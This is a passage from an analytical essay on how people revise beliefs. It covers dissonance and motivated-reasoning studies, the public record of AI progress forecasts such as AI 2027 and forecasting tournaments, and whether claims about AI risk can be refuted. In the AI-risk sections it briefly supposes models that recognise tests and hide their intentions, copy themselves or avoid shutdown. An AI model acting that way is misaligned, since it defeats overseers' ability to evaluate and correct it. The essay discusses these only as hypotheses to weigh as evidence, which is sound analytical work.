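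Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a much larger version, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people. Students spent up to five minutes writing in favour of a policy they disliked, such as higher tuition fees, and were told that a university committee would read their arguments. Experimenters told some students that taking part was completely up to them and asked them to sign a consent form, but told others simply to begin. A comparison group, also free to refuse, suggested topics for future committees instead.

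Students who had a choice rated their freedom to refuse at 6.5 out of 9, against 4.4 for those who had none. The two groups' attitudes to the policy afterwards were practically the same, at 2.60 and 2.66. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the margin of error excludes the modest effect of 0.2 that the team had planned for. Leaving out students who refused or ignored the instructions did not change the result.

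One comparison did come out as predicted, with students who wrote in favour of higher fees ending up more favourable to them than students who wrote about something else. Dissonance could explain that, but so could spending five minutes thinking of good arguments for higher fees. The choice condition was meant to distinguish these explanations, but it had no detectable effect.

After critics replied, the replication team answered in *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) that much of the older research has the same weaknesses, including samples too small to trust. Defenders can look outside the laboratory to *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, which brings together work on military conscripts, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. But the Harmon-Joneses had relied more on laboratory experiments than on Dorothy Martin's group to defend the theory, and the team had repeated the most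 popular kind of experiment.

This is weak evidence about Shawyer, because writing a short essay on tuition fees gives people a tiny stake compared with his two decades of work. The experiment also measured what people believe after they act against their opinions, not after they watch a forecast fail.

### Gun control and skin cream

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his co-authors studied stakes that people already had. Their theory of identity-protective reasoning holds that people interpret evidence so as to stay in agreement with their group. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed Americans a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The largest number in the table is 223, but only 75% of the users improved,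 compared with 84% of the others, so the cream did harm. Other participants saw the same kind of table about a gun ban and crime.

Kahan (2017) found that people who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, answers split along party lines, and the split was wider among people who were good with numbers. Kahan concluded that people use whatever skill they have to reach the answer their side prefers.

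The finding that people favour congenial answers has held up better than the finding that numerate people do so more. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found the first but not the second. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their study differed from his in size and in the diversity of its participants, and that calling it a failed replication was misleading. A 2017 guest post on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan's group reported the numeracy effect again in a large online sample. In another study, 746 western Europeans who judged data on immigration favoured congenial answers, but the more numerate were not more polarised.

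Kahan's objection was fair, and it has the same form as Shawyer's complaint about the cavity. It also implied that the effect would return in a study without those flaws. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 paper on the debate, reports that Stagnaro and colleagues took the complaints into account in 2023 and still found no effect. That should lower confidence that numeracy makes bias worse, but it doesn't refute the simpler claim that people are less critical of results they like.

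### How much identity explains

Even the simpler claim can be explained without loyalty to a political group. Someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to double-check a table showing the opposite, whatever her friends would think. Kahan's participants differed in their politics and in what they already believed about guns, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

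Tetlock's experts set their own standard for how much to update, so his figures allow a rough split between general doubt and bias toward their own views. Hedgehogs fell 20% short of their standard after good news and 81% short after bad news. The 20% could be ordinary doubt about their own estimates. Doubt that applies equally to good and bad news accounts for 20 of the 81 points, and the other 61, about three-quarters, depend on whether the news favored their views. Foxes fell 40% short after good news and 41% short after bad news, a difference of 1 point.

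Identity explains at most three-quarters in hedgehogs. People naturally look harder for flaws in a test whose result surprised them, and some of the flaws they find are real. Hedgehogs' reliance on one big theory is also a way of thinking, which is different from having a salary or reputation that depends on the theory. But few experts allowed their rivals the excuses they made for themselves, which is hard to explain as an honest search for flaws.

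Atanasov's forecasters had little personal stake in their questions, and they revised their forecasts by so nearly the right amount that correcting the error would hardly have helped. This fits the idea that personal stakes cause most of the error in how people revise their beliefs. But the forecasters could also see their scores and rankings all season, and regular feedback might help people with a great deal to lose revise similarly well.

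So identity probably explains much of the refusal to update among a minority, mainly founders and others whose names are attached to the claim. Ordinary followers have less to lose, and different starting beliefs and honest doubts about the test are usually enough to explain why they don't update. The experiments give little reason to assume that a person who still believes is protecting her identity. Telling the two groups apart requires the kind of estimates Tetlock collected, which people gave before the result and which covered both success and failure. Nobody collected such estimates from the EmDrive's supporters before the Dresden test, so any division of them into the two groups is a guess.

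## How forecasts of AI progress have fared and been revised

Unlike the EmDrive's supporters, AI forecasters have for years published probabilities that something will happen by a given date, and many of those dates have passed. In some ways they resemble the other enthusiast communities. They follow every new model, argue on the same few websites and have tied their reputations to a view of where the technology is going. But many of them fear AI as much as they admire it, and some would be relieved to be wrong.

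### Learning too well from early failures

Early forecasts of AI progress were far too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. Eight years later, he had postponed the date by sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

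Some of the famous quotations are unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same reporter got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Unlike cold fusion's supporters, most AI researchers changed their minds. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most of the field had realised how hard the problem was, and when funding returned in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming.

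Wariness of hype later contributed to the opposite mistake. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland had a median date of 2060 for AI that would transform the world, meaning that he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. He chose a late date partly because he believed that people drawn to AI and its dangers lean towards early ones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which he co-wrote, records that in July 2022 he admitted he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of language models and moved his median to 2050.

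### Forecasts that have come due

Lifland was not alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. It ran from June to 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on tests.

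| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each row, between 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, and someone who had no idea which group understood AI better should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than either group thought,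 so the combined ratio should be higher than any single one and much lower than 65.

The same people were too hopeful about green technology, so general caution doesn't explain the error. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the existing trend. On AI, people who considered themselves hard-headed would often have done better by extending the trend of the past few years.

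The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked forecasters similarly in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, he judged the Metaculus crowd and his own forecasts the best, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, forecasters from the platform Hypermind. This is weak confirmation, since two of his five entries came from the same tournament and another was his own.

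Later forecasters, who had seen ChatGPT, predicted AI's test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
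| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

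The forecasts of test scores were too high in some cases and too low in others, as expected when forecasters are honestly uncertain. But OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, so some respondents may have had the advantage of seeing the biggest jump before they answered.

The revenue forecasts were much worse. Many people assumed that sales would double or triple in a year, but they grew almost fivefold. A group that was unusually excited about AI still underestimated how much customers would pay for it, and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Revenue is also easier to score than other parts of the economy. The tournament's questions about how many people work, and how much of US output comes from software and information services, can't be scored until 2030. Even a well-written question can become impossible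 to score, as when the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion and OpenAI abolished the category.

Forecasts from larger surveys of AI researchers can rarely be checked, because they concern distant events. AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at AI conferences when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. In 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the date was 2047, thirteen years earlier. But the 2023 respondents gave 2116 as the date when all occupations could be fully automated, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Since a change in wording moved the answer by 69 years, a shift of thirteen is hard to interpret. The two surveys also reached different sets of people, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind.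 In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is designed to follow experts' forecasts over time and could eventually show whether individuals revise them.

### AI 2027 and where its dates went

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have left the best record of named people revising their forecasts in public. *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its own programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of that year.

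Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, was already known for his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists exceptions. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, earlier than he had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy the same year, when he had expected it in 2025. The flood of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive. He expected too little in the first two cases, and the third error was about society. The grader, Scott Alexander, co-authored the new scenario, so he was not neutral. But the essay is public and dated, and anyone can repeat the grading.

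When the team later gave dates after 2027, newspapers reported that it had backed down. The team objected that 2027 had only been the most likely single year. A technology can't arrive before today but might take decades, so the median falls later than the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team added an explanation to the scenario's foreword in November 2025. Forecasters often offer such explanations only after a forecast starts to fail, but Alexander had already subtitled his April announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team admits that it had not displayed its medians prominently, and the year in the title was bound to get more attention.

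The table gives their medians for what they now call top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Scenario published |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in the team's model; signs that AI tools were slowing some programmers |
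| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A new model; progress slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do |
| November 2026 | 35–65% by the end of 2027 (whole team) | As left | An estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the AI 2027 team moved through 2025 towards the later forecast that the company had contributed to the project, then abruptly moved back early in 2026. Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years and has since returned roughly to where it started.

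These revisions are evidence against the simplest accusation, that the team would keep its dates whatever happened. People defending a belief tied to their identity don't usually publish a longer timeline four months after their most famous work. But the revisions don't show that each change was the right size. A well-informed forecaster can lengthen a timeline and then shorten it as the news changes, and a forecaster who overreacts to each new model would produce the same pattern.

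The calculations behind the dates depend heavily on judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a group that tests AI systems, counts 33 adjustable numbers in the team's model. One of them controls whether AI's abilities grow faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The model can keep the team's assumptions consistent, but a date that one uncertain input can shift by 21 years mostly reflects the judgement of whoever chose that input.

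### How the team graded itself

Kokotajlo's team deserves credit for making numerical predictions that could be proved wrong. It predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualised revenue, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on the team's decision, made afterwards, to average by category of prediction, which gave 58–66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thought less informative. That reason is sensible, and the choice produced the lower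 estimate.

Another scoring choice made the forecast look better. METR measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Progress on this measure ran at 66% of the pace in the team's published graph. But the graph contained an error, and progress ran at 104% of the pace on a typical corrected path. The team reported both figures. Readers in April 2025 could only have seen the graph, so 66% is the right figure for scoring what the team told the public.

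In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from 65% to 70–90%. It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the SWE-bench forecast that had missed. Removing expired predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure the current pace, but because the calculation changed, the higher estimate doesn't by itself show that AI sped up. The team also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and wondered whether it had picked the wrong poll for its biggest miss, public concern about AI.

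The team converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. The scenario allows 1.75 years from April 2025 to the start of 2027, when automated coding begins. At 75% of that pace, the same period takes 2.33 years and ends in mid-2027. This method can show that the scenario is running late, but not that it is wrong. The team does say to check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", but nobody has written down how many misses like China would count as veering off.

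The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains the revision that comes closest to moving the goalposts. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would need an AI able to complete tasks worth three years of human work, 80% of the time. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. He also estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, cutting the requirement to a third moves the milestone about six months earlier, which accounts for roughly a third of the change in his forecast that quarter.

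He had a real reason, since a model that is more useful than its measured task length suggests is evidence that the bar was too high. But Opus 4.6 was also in the task-length data. If its strong score there and the impression it made on him reflect the same skill, he counted that skill twice.

Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents implied that there was no such condition, but the team admits that some members had been assuming it all along. Stating the condition in advance is much better than blaming a regulator later, but any substantial slowdown would make the forecasts impossible to score.

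### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most of the November revision rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. They calculated that this put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would exist before 2029. By November, every member of the team expected it in 2027.

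In February, the team had put studies of how much AI speeds up research at the top of a list of things to watch, so the update was not an after-the-fact search for good news. But the list fell short of a set of proper signposts because the team had not said how far a given result would change its views. The research speedup had also been the measure on which reality looked furthest behind the scenario. In an exchange with the critical blog Second Thoughts, the team explained that the low score came mostly from cutting its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. Within a few months, the speedup went from the scenario's worst miss to five months ahead of schedule, which suggests that it is changing very fast or is hard to measure, and probably both.

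Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Google credited extra computing power and investment. On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

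The two statements could both be true. AI may have contributed a lot to recent models without making the line on Google's index any steeper, for example if progress by other means was getting harder. Or the speed-up may have come after the data in the October report. But the report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements. The interview included none, and a senior executive has reasons to sound impressive. The report is also a reason for caution about extending METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry.

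*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more detailed objection. Tadepalli had written an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, but grew uncomfortable with his conclusion. He thinks extra computing power for experiments, rather than AI labour, may account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also points out that people who expect superintelligence to take decades usually grant that AI might automate AI research. They doubt this would quickly produce a machine that is expert at everything else, because the data for other kinds of work is hard to collect. A report about research speed at one company doesn't bear on that question, so it shouldn't change their minds.

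### Sceptics before and after 2026

Sceptics of current methods have the longer list of failed expectations. The best-known is that progress was about to stop. The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that AI has got past every such named barrier within a couple of years. But he opposes the sceptics, and his claim leaves out weaknesses that they described more loosely and that remain, such as how much data AI needs to learn something.

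Some forecasts of AI progress are too loose to test. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Their answers gave no numerical probability or deadline, so no result could prove them wrong.

The 2026 results should have changed many forecasts. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, when the best AI scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. A common reply is that passing such a test is little evidence of real AI, because computers mastered chess without becoming intelligent, but that failing it would show real AI is far away.

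Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic who would have been reassured if AI had failed a test has to be alarmed when it succeeds, unless she expected it to succeed anyway. Suppose she gives human-level AI a 10% chance within ten years. She thinks AI has a 60% chance of mastering the test within 14 months if human-level AI is coming in that time, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If AI fails the test, her confidence that human-level AI is coming falls to about 5%. If AI succeeds, her confidence has to rise to 40%. If she had expected AI to succeed either way, failure would have surprised her, but success would barely change her estimate.

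Ege Erdil can honestly make that defence. Now a researcher at Google DeepMind, he has argued for long timelines for years. According to Epoch AI's account of the 2025 survey, he and Lifland disagreed less about how fast test scores would rise than about whether the scores measure progress towards human-level AI. He had therefore allowed for something like the FrontierMath result before it happened, so it counts only a little against his view.

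Erdil has nevertheless changed his forecast. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and a colleague under the title "AGI is still 30 years away". Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. The size of the change is uncertain because Patel may have chosen the interview's title, and AGI and full automation may not be the same event. Erdil now gives about a 20% chance that runaway AI development will produce machines more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot.

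Patel's views have moved further. He once wrote that models were getting more impressive as fast as optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as pessimists predicted. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had come to expect superintelligence by 2030. That follows from his earlier remark if he took METR's estimate as evidence that usefulness had started to catch up.

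Some sceptics have kept their positions. In September, Naam (2026) argued against a fast, self-feeding take-off in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The blog's host introduced him as someone who had foreseen the collapse in solar power prices, so his doubts about AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. METR and Google DeepMind have since given different answers to the question in his title.

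Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said there were decent arguments for very fast progress that year, which might mean AI completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by the summer. In August he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that this hadn't happened, though the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before. He later moved in the other direction in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raising his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He added that his guesses were unstable.

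Greenblatt also made Anthropic's forecast testable. Anthropic had said it expected enormously capable AI by early 2027, in wording that sometimes sounded like more than a 50% chance and sometimes less. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt worked out what would have to be true for the forecast to hold, and predicted that it would clearly prove wrong by mid-2027. He did expect that by then AI could usually finish a research engineer's full day of work alone. AI agents can already do about that much on software tasks, so his moderate forecast has held up or was slightly slow, while Anthropic's still has a few months left.

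### Excuses on both sides

Both camps use several excuses from Tetlock's list. Kokotajlo's team treats the slow year of 2025 as an error of timing, as does a sceptic who says that AI will still hit a wall. The team wondered whether it had chosen the right poll, and sceptics question the tests. The condition about government slowdowns allows for an outside shock, as does attributing Anthropic's acceleration to more computing power. Epoch AI's author, puzzled by the SWE-bench miss, suggested that it might be random chance and that forecasters shouldn't change much because of it.

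Any of these excuses may be valid. Tetlock caught experts making excuses for themselves that they didn't allow their rivals, and the same check works here. Someone who forgives AI 2027 when progress has run at 65% of the speed it predicted should forgive a sceptic who was wrong by a similar factor. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025 can't call their miss bad luck unless they would accept the same excuse from a forecaster who gave it a 97% chance and was wrong.

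Most of the large errors in forecasting AI's performance on tests of ability have been underestimates, so sceptics have had more errors to explain. But those who expected rapid change have been too early in their forecasts of how society would react, such as those on propaganda, public concern and Chinese policy. Revenue is an exception, since even the enthusiasts' forecasts were too low.

### What would count as real AI

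Part of the disagreement arises because the standard for machine intelligence keeps changing. In the 1950s and 1960s, some researchers thought that a machine that played great chess would have captured the essence of intelligence. When such a machine arrived, people concluded that chess required less intelligence than they had supposed. They were right about chess, but if people draw the same conclusion after every success, no success can count as evidence of machine intelligence.

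Believers have also changed what they forecast. Kokotajlo forecast human–machine parity in 2018, a "point of no return" in 2020, the automation of 99% of remote jobs in 2023, and later top-expert-dominating AI. The team joined these into one graph of his "AGI" dates and explained what each number had meant. Some of the early movement in the graph may come from these changes in what he was forecasting. In November 2026 the headline milestone was an AI that could replace a company's researchers, which should arrive sooner than one that is expert at everything.

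The 2022 tournament avoided the problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The rule is clear, but it depends on what Bostrom is willing to say, so a forecaster could be right about AI and still get the question wrong.

Erdil and Kokotajlo have done better by disagreeing about an event with a deadline. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects more than that, so if these predictions came true, they would be little evidence about which forecaster is right. The runaway before 2029 is a better test. If Kokotajlo's probability for it is taken as 60% and Erdil's as 20%, its arrival would triple the odds that Kokotajlo's view is right, and its absence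 would halve them. Someone who now thinks the two equally likely to be right would then give Kokotajlo's view a 75% chance if the runaway happened and 33% if it didn't, provided that nobody had deliberately slowed AI down in the meantime.

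## Forecasts of AI risk and what would count against them

Erdil and Kokotajlo will know by 2029 whether runaway AI progress has arrived, but forecasts of AI risk usually cover a much longer period. The standard question is how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100. A bad answer could therefore go unexposed for 74 years, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to confirm the forecast. The EmDrive's supporters had the Dresden result to react to, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe may never get evidence as clear in time to learn from it.

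### Whether claims about AI risk can be refuted

Critics charge that nothing could count against claims about AI risk. If a model behaves well in a test, a worried observer can say that it is still too weak to be dangerous, or that it recognised the test and hid its intentions. If it behaves badly, the observer counts that as confirmation. This breaks Bayes' rule, because if bad behaviour is evidence for the risk, good behaviour must be evidence against it, even if only weak evidence. Sceptics make the same mistake when they are reassured by AI failing a test but dismiss the result when it passes.

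Good behaviour in tests should lower the probability of danger, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that models on the way to becoming dangerous misbehave in 30% of tests and harmless ones in 10%. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a clean test has one of 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability of danger should move to 43% after misbehaviour and to 16% after a clean test. If the model can recognise tests, ten clean tests are little stronger evidence than one, because the same concealment would explain all ten. Worried forecasters can fairly call a clean test weak evidence, but it still counts against their view.

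The claim is easier to check when it is broken into parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* identifies four beliefs that separate worried forecasters from sceptics. Most of these beliefs imply something people could observe long before 2100.

| What worried forecasters believe | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| AI will far exceed people in all relevant skills within decades | Progress stalls for years while spending keeps growing |
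| AI systems will often develop goals that could lead to extinction | More capable models follow their instructions more reliably, even when they think nobody is watching |
| An advanced AI would be able to kill everyone | Experts keep looking for a workable way to do it and keep failing |
| Society will respond badly to the danger | Companies and governments catch dangerous behaviour early and stop releases |

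The charge applies most strongly to the third row. People's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that something much cleverer couldn't find one, and nobody can run an experiment to check. Sceptics have a similar problem, since "it has never happened before" would remain true until the first time it happened.

Splitting a forecast into premises can also give a false sense of precision. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* builds an estimate from 11 claims. If each claim has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the total is about 9%, and at 90% each it is 31%. Few people can tell whether they believe something at 80% or at 90%, yet over 11 claims that difference more than triples the total. The author's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year. Some of the 11 probabilities had changed, but the author gives more weight to dropping a correction for personal bias and other factors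 outside the model, a change of method that required no new observation about AI.

Some forecasts of AI risk can be checked soon. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If they are right, about two of the 18 areas should suffer a catastrophe on average. Five years without one would count against the panel, but how much depends on whether the risks are linked. If the panel is right, the chance of no catastrophe in any of the 18 areas is at most 15% if the areas are independent, but could be as high as 90% if a single cause drives them all.

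### Two attempts to change minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 paid participants for persuading each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert finished by putting the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

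In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. He found it awkward to be so far from both the superforecasters and the domain experts, and asked whether people like him should lower their estimates.

The format explains some of the failure. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled arguing in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one waited more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. Effective altruism is a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Very small probabilities are also hard to state. Members of the public gave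 estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Wording probably affects professional forecasters less, but nobody had tested that.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

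| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

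The worried group lowered its odds by a quarter and the sceptics raised theirs by a fifth, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the stalemate. More likely, the participants had heard most of the arguments before they signed up, so hearing them again gave them no reason to change their minds.

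The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had gained dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even a top crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* similarly reports that participants in the earlier tournament agreed much more about what AI would do in the near term than about how dangerous it was.

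The two sides started with different worldviews. The sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been. The worried group had in mind the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

One reader of the results argued that if a long argument fails to move people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The reader also thought the worried side had more reason for bias, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. The worried side's identity could plausibly depend on being right, but the study can't show that this affected anyone's forecast. A better hint of group influence is that both groups thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. Following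 informed colleagues can be sensible, but it also means that members of a group may wait for one another to change their minds.

### Yudkowsky's record

When arguments don't settle a question, people often ask who has been right before. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the original arguments that AI could kill everyone, wrote in 2022 as though that outcome was nearly certain. A critic on an effective altruism forum replied that Yudkowsky had made dramatic, overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. In his late teens and early twenties, he thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would probably kill everyone within about a decade.

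The critic admitted to deliberately picking weak examples, so they are poor evidence of how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Almost anyone who publishes bold predictions for 25 years will make some embarrassing ones. But the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current one, so it deserves more weight than an unrelated mistake from his youth.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim, and that researchers who once dismissed him had moved a long way towards his views. They thought his record showed that he is good at finding ideas worth taking seriously. The critic accepted that he was original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's foresight is a good reason to have studied AI risk early, but a much weaker reason to believe that the risk is 99% rather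 than 5%. Someone who reaches an idea before everyone else may simply need less evidence to be convinced.

Sceptics can't settle the matter with track records either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. So neither the superforecasters' large misses on AI test scores nor their general record of accuracy shows whether their low estimates of extinction risk are right.

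### Crying wolf

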